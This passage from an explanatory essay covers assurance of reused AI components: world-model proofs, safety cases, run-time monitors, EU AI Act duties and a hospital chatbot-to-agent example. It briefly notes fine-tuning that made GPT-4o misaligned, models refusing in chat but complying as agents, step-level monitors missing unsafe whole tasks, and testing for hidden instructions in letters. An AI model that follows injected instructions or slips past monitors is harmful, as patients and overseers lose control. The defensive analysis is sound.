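Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, found out how hard that is. They wanted to prove that small steering networks would keep a simulated car in its lane in fog, at night and in low sun. A standard formula for fog produced fairly realistic pictures, but the networks reacted to them much more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. The researchers instead took two pictures from the same spot, one clear and one foggy, and blended them:

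picture(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear), with s between 0 and 1.

One calculation then covered every value of s. It also showed why testing only the two ends was not enough, since one network's largest steering error occurred at an intermediate strength. However, an equal blend of two pictures does not necessarily match what a camera sees in thinner fog, and a blend of day and night is a poor picture of dusk. The researchers had to leave out rain because the simulator draws it at random. They conclude that these methods are limited by the modelling of such disturbances, not by the power of the proof tools.

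Another approach is to write assumptions about the network's outputs instead of its input images. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses an autonomous aircraft without its vision network and calculates which sequences of outputs from that network would keep the aircraft safe. This gives the weakest assumption sufficient for safety, so it rules out no network that would have been safe. A monitor can check the assumption during operation and provide the warning that learned components normally lack. However, this approach can't predict whether the network will satisfy the assumption at a new airport.

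### Narrow components and general models

The proofs are good evidence that engineers can state useful assumptions for narrow components. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, measured in units that any aviation engineer understands, and everyone agrees that a collision is a failure. Under these conditions, researchers have found more precise limits than any the Ariane engineers wrote down about BH. The blood count rule for the sepsis model shows that a component can have a clear and useful condition even without a proof.

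For general models, the opposite view, that any list of assumptions will be incomplete, is more convincing. A language model accepts almost any text, and its customers keep finding new uses for it. There is also no agreed formal definition of a safe answer for a proof tool to check against. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes both the size of neural networks and the limited range of properties that people can express as current problems for verification. Ghalan and colleagues see a similar conflict in driving, where safety standards call for engineers to list the ways a component can fail, but the networks that drive best are the hardest to describe in this way.

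An incomplete list can still be useful, though. A list of the SRI's restrictions that included the limit on horizontal velocity could have saved the rocket, even if it left out others. A more serious problem than incompleteness is that, for a general model, most entries on the list will describe failures that somebody has already seen. An engineer could have derived the limit on BH from the code before anything went wrong, but Epic learned about the blood counts from test results, and researchers learned about the effects of fine-tuning from experiments.

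The two positions conflict less when a company gives a general model a narrow job. If the company uses a language model only to sort incoming letters among ten departments, it can write down which languages the letters are in, how long they are and what counts as a mistake, and it can test the model on last year's letters. These assumptions are about the job rather than the whole model, so they will be of little use to a company that wants the same model to answer letters.

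## What must be shown again when an assured AI component is reused

When a company reuses an AI component that it has good evidence about, some of that evidence will still be valid, and repeating every test would waste money. But tests, proofs and service records are valid only under certain conditions, and the new use may break some of those conditions without anyone noticing.

Researchers and engineers have proposed three ways to assure a reused component, which a project can combine. Developers can prove that the component is safe under written assumptions, so that the next user only has to check that those assumptions hold. They can make a new argument that the whole system is safe in its new setting. Or they can monitor the assumptions while the system runs and switch control to a simpler component if an assumption fails.

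### Proof against a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious version of the first approach. It proposes that safety-critical AI systems come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't. In terms of contracts, the world model supplies the assumptions A, and the specification supplies the guarantees G.

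Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide. At the lowest level there is no world model, and the assumptions are hidden in the training data and the way developers built the system. Higher up, human experts audit the whole model, or engineers prove that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

No world model is perfect, so they also show how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and someone has proved the system safe for n steps according to the model. The probability that the system is safe in reality is then at least

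(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed probability is 96% over 40 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Somebody has to estimate ε again when a component moves to a new setting, because a model that is accurate for a warehouse may not be accurate for a hospital.

The main objection to this is that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software testing tool, said that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong, and thinks that even small language models are far too large for current proof tools.

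Andrew Dickson makes a similar point about NASA's Perseverance lander in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The engineers had a guarantee that the on-board software would run as designed, but no proof that the lander would reach the surface of Mars safely or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal against both critics, mainly by arguing that a world model can be vague and still be true. For example, a model that only predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. This argument works well for Flight 501, because protecting the SRI required only an upper limit on horizontal velocity during the first 40 seconds, not the exact trajectory.

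This approach works less well for people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person in the model a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for every one. But if a driver's set includes swerving across the road at any moment, hardly any way of driving is provably safe. If engineers leave that behaviour out, the proof depends on an assumption that will sometimes be false.

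The other reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps anyone reusing a component, because they can compare the written assumptions with the new setting, but the model contains only what its makers thought of.

AI could make world models easier to write, but recent results suggest that people would have to check them closely. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), researchers asked language models to turn descriptions of situations into formal models. Of 135 models of games, 134 passed a mechanical check that they were well formed, but only 28 exactly matched the reference version. The language models tended to add features that the games didn't have, such as an extra level of bidding. For open-ended situations, most left out features that belonged there. The benchmark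 is small, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks, but the mechanical check missed most of the errors.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports the same pattern when language models translate ordinary instructions into formal specifications. The specifications are usually well formed but often differ in meaning from the instructions, so a valid proof based on one can still give false assurance. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that checking only a robot's program makes it look more reliable than it is in the physical world.

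Dalrymple directs Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the British government agency ARIA. The programme first aimed to show that powerful AI should act only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". In an interview with Dalrymple, ARIA (2025) explained that general AI models had improved faster than the programme's designers expected, so the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its mathematical tools and would broaden the tools instead.

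### Machine-written proofs for 123 software libraries

Proofs about ordinary software already take much less time than they used to. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code written for other programs to reuse. Such work used to take experts years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem needed a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

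The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. A 100-byte input has about 10²⁴¹ possible values, so no fuzz test can try them all. Claude wrote proofs that the compiled test programs would exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on every input under 64 megabytes. Rocq, a program for checking proofs, confirmed each step.

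Each proof holds under conditions that a new user can compare with their own system:

- The user's program calls the library in the same way as one of the 239 test programs.
- The input is smaller than 64 megabytes.
- The program runs as a single thread, so no two parts of it work at the same time.
- It runs on a RISC-V processor under Linux, and both behave as the proof's model describes.
- It stays within a fixed amount of memory.

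Claude also patched bugs it found along the way, so anyone still using the old version of a patched library has no proof for that version.

Many users will not meet the fourth condition. Far more systems run on x86 processors than on RISC-V, and a compiler turns the same source code into different instructions for each. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a separate project that has proved how one complete x86 program behaves under Linux. The researchers work on the compiled machine code so that they don't have to trust the compiler. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, so moving a proof from one to the other takes considerable work.

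An attempt to prove that the SRI software does not crash on any input would have failed at the unprotected conversion of BH, where static analysis would also have raised an alarm.

But not crashing is one of the easiest properties to state. A library that reads dates may never crash and still confuse 3 April with 4 March. The libraries are also conventional code, so these proofs show how well the approach works on the software around an AI model rather than on the model itself.

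### A new safety case for the whole system

The second approach starts from the safety case, which makes a claim about a stated setting. If the setting changes, the developers have to show which parts of the old argument still hold.

The best-known method for assuring components that learn from data comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Developers collect evidence at each stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, counts 34 items of evidence.

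The order of the stages explains how a move can invalidate evidence about an unchanged network. A vehicle travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 metres a second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres, and a loaded lorry that manages only 5 needs 40 metres. (These figures are for illustration and ignore reaction time.)

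Suppose developers trained and tested the network on pedestrians up to 30 metres away. It meets the car's requirement, but on the lorry it has to recognise people more than 30 metres away, and there is no evidence that it can. Moving the network to the lorry changes a safety requirement, which affects the data, the training and the tests. Evidence that the network recognises people at 20 metres remains valid if the lorry's camera has a similar view.

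York has also published SACE, which gives guidance on the complete system. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, SACE sits above AMLAS and has eight stages that take account of the system's environment. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adapts AMLAS to health care. For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024, which extends the existing safety standards to AI and calls for an assurance argument.

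*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats a proof as one kind of evidence for a safety case, to be judged by whether the system the developers verified matches the one they built and whether readers can trace the proof's assumptions. It also accepts expert judgement where data are lacking, provided the experts are diverse and open about their uncertainty.

Critics can also attack this approach for relying on expert judgement, since the decision to leave BH unprotected relied on it too. A new argument helps only if someone outside the project questions its substance, as the inquiry board wanted. The people who write the argument usually want the reuse to go ahead, and the easiest way to achieve that is to resubmit the old argument under a new title.

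A more technical objection is that the guidance doesn't fit general models well. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AMLAS as guidance for offline supervised learning, in which developers train a component before use on examples with known right answers. A language model that writes free text and uses tools has no complete set of right answers to test against. The same paper notes that the EU's aviation safety agency began with guidance for machine learning that assists humans. That guidance would not cover a component that first gave advice and was later allowed to act alone.

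### Monitoring the assumptions in operation

Engineers can also prepare for some assumptions to fail, which is known as run-time assurance. An advanced component does the work, a monitor checks whether its assumptions still hold, and a simpler fallback takes over if they don't. This approach complements proofs, and Dalrymple and colleagues include it in their example of a self-driving car. Outside its normal conditions, the car follows a smaller set of core safety rules, with a backup that assumes less about its surroundings.

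A component's contract specifies the conditions in which it is safe. The fallback's contract must cover some conditions that the advanced component's does not, because the fallback is useful only where it is safe and the advanced component is not. If both contracts cover the same conditions, the fallback stops being safe whenever the advanced component does.

The two SRIs were a simple form of this arrangement, but they ran the same software on the same flight, so B equalled A. Calculating attitude without alignment would have been a better fallback because it did not depend on the size of BH.

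The monitor also has to react early enough. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a design called black-box simplex, in which engineers check only that the advanced component's next action will leave the system in a state from which the fallback can still recover. They don't have to prove that the component is always safe.

For the lorry, the fallback could be to brake fully. If the monitor checks the distance to an obstacle every half-second, the lorry may travel another 10 metres before the next check. The monitor must therefore intervene unless the distance is at least

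20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 50 metres.

On a wet road the lorry might brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, and the required distance would be 90 metres. A monitor set up for dry roads would let the lorry come within 60 metres, which is too close for the fallback to work. The monitor and the fallback depend on their own assumptions, which engineers must check again when the system moves.

Some broken assumptions are easy to detect. A monitor can compare a measurement with a stated range, or an outcome with the world model's prediction. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that nobody had proved how accurate this approximation was, but that a monitor could detect when the real ball behaved differently from the simulated one. Monitors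 can also check an action before it happens. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes SafeGate, which rejects unsafe commands to a robot and checks written safety contracts before the robot moves.

A change in the mix of cases is much harder to detect, because each input may look normal. Suppose an AI component makes mistakes in 2% of cases, and the rate doubles to 4% after it is moved to a new setting. Staff would need to check a random sample of about 390 cases to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase, if they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 20 checks a day, that takes almost three weeks. If nobody finds out the right answers, this monitoring can't detect the change at all.

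*Toward Safe LLM Agents* ranks run-time monitoring as the most mature approach for agents based on language models, and the only one that companies have demonstrably deployed, but its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. The survey's most important result comes from a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably make the outcome of the whole task safe. Two later benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

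For example, an agent moving a patient's appointment might first cancel the old one, which the monitor allows, and then try to book a slot that the monitor blocks. Both of the monitor's decisions are correct, but the patient now has no appointment.

Some monitors use a language model themselves. *When the World Is the Test Suite* also covers RoboGuard, which relies on a trusted language model to turn safety rules into formal ones for the robot's situation. If that model was trained on much the same text as the model it supervises, both may misinterpret an unusual situation in the same way. That would be a common-mode failure like the one on Flight 501, and testing the two models separately would not show how often it occurs.

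### What the EU requires model providers to pass on

All three approaches need information that often only the original developer has. The inquiry board wanted suppliers to declare every restriction on the use of critical equipment. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes a similar but weaker duty for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models.

Article 53 requires a model's provider to give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. It must help them understand what the model can and can't do. An annex lists the minimum contents, including:

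- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it suits
- the provider's rules on acceptable use
- how the model can interact with outside hardware and software
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the data used for training and testing, including where they came from

This duty has applied since August 2025, though most open-source models are exempt. A hospital could learn from the list how long a text the model can process. But the list doesn't explicitly require the provider to state the conditions of its safety tests, such as whether the model had access to tools, so a company planning to turn a chat model into an agent may have to ask the provider about them.

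A company that modifies a model can become a provider itself. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative threshold, which a modification meets if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The new provider's duties then cover only the modification.

The computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. The fine-tuning on insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned would have taken a tiny fraction of the computing power used in its original training. A company could weaken a model's safety training with similar fine-tuning and stay far below the computing-power threshold.

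The Act has separate rules for complete systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies such a system, or if it changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The rule on changed purpose comes close to the lesson of Flight 501, because it applies even if nobody has changed the software.

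These duties are not yet in force. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). Under the new dates given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside regulated products. Most of the rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments also give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

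### From chat assistant to appointment agent

In an invented example, a hospital uses a language model to answer patients' questions about opening hours and how to prepare for a blood test. The model has worked well for a year. The hospital now wants to connect the same model, with unchanged weights, to its booking system so that the model can move and cancel appointments.

If this agent only moves appointments at patients' request, it probably falls outside the high-risk categories of the AI Act. If the hospital also let it rank emergency patients by urgency, it would become a triage system, which the Act does list as high-risk. The hospital has to examine its old evidence in either case:

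| Assumption | Old evidence | Does it still apply? | What the hospital must test or argue again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model is the one the developer tested | Version number and test report | Yes, until someone fine-tunes or updates it | Repeat the main tests after every change |
| The model understands what patients ask | Tests on questions in English and a year of use | Partly, because patients now ask for changes as well as facts | Test real requests, including unclear dates and relatives who write for a patient |
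| The model refuses harmful requests | Refusal tests in chat | Not reliably, because models may refuse in chat and comply as agents | Repeat the tests with the booking tools connected |
| A person reads the answer before anything happens | None, because chat always worked this way | No | Decide which changes need confirmation, and measure how many errors it catches |
| Instructions come only from the patient | Tests with patients' messages | No, because the agent also reads notes and letters | Hide instructions in these texts and test whether the agent follows them |
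| A mistake is easy to correct | Patients could ask again | No, because another patient may take the cancelled slot | Test whether staff can reverse every type of change |
| The assistant can't reveal private data | It had no access to records | No | Show that each conversation can reach only one patient's record |
| The program that opens uploaded letters doesn't crash | A proof for one thread on a RISC-V processor | No, if the hospital's x86 server handles several letters at once | Obtain a new proof, or isolate the program so that a crash does no harm |
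| Staff can take over | The telephone desk answered questions that the assistant could not | Only while the desk is open | Test a handover at night and during a failure of the booking system |

The fourth row may matter most. Suppose the model misunderstands 2% of requests, and patients who read its answers used to notice nine out of ten of these mistakes. With 500 requests a day, the model misunderstands ten, and only one of those mistakes used to have consequences. If the agent acts immediately, all ten mistakes have consequences. The model's error rate hasn't changed, so testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

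The hospital can make some of these assumptions unnecessary. A small conventional program between the model and the booking system could always book the new slot before releasing the old one. Engineers could then prove that no patient loses an appointment through a half-finished change, whatever the model outputs. This program would work like a cap on BH. The proof would still depend on how the booking system behaves, for example when two people request the same slot at once.

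No such rule can determine whether a patient who wrote "next Tuesday" meant tomorrow or the week after. The hospital needs to test this with real requests, and it could have the agent repeat the full date and wait for a yes. A monitor could stop the agent and pass new requests to the telephone desk if cancellations suddenly doubled. The desk would need its own way to look up appointments, because staff who relied on a list written by the agent would repeat its mistakes.

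The table will also go out of date. The developer may replace the model, or a children's clinic, where parents will write most of the messages, may ask to join. The hospital could therefore record next to each assumption which events should prompt a new check and who will do it.
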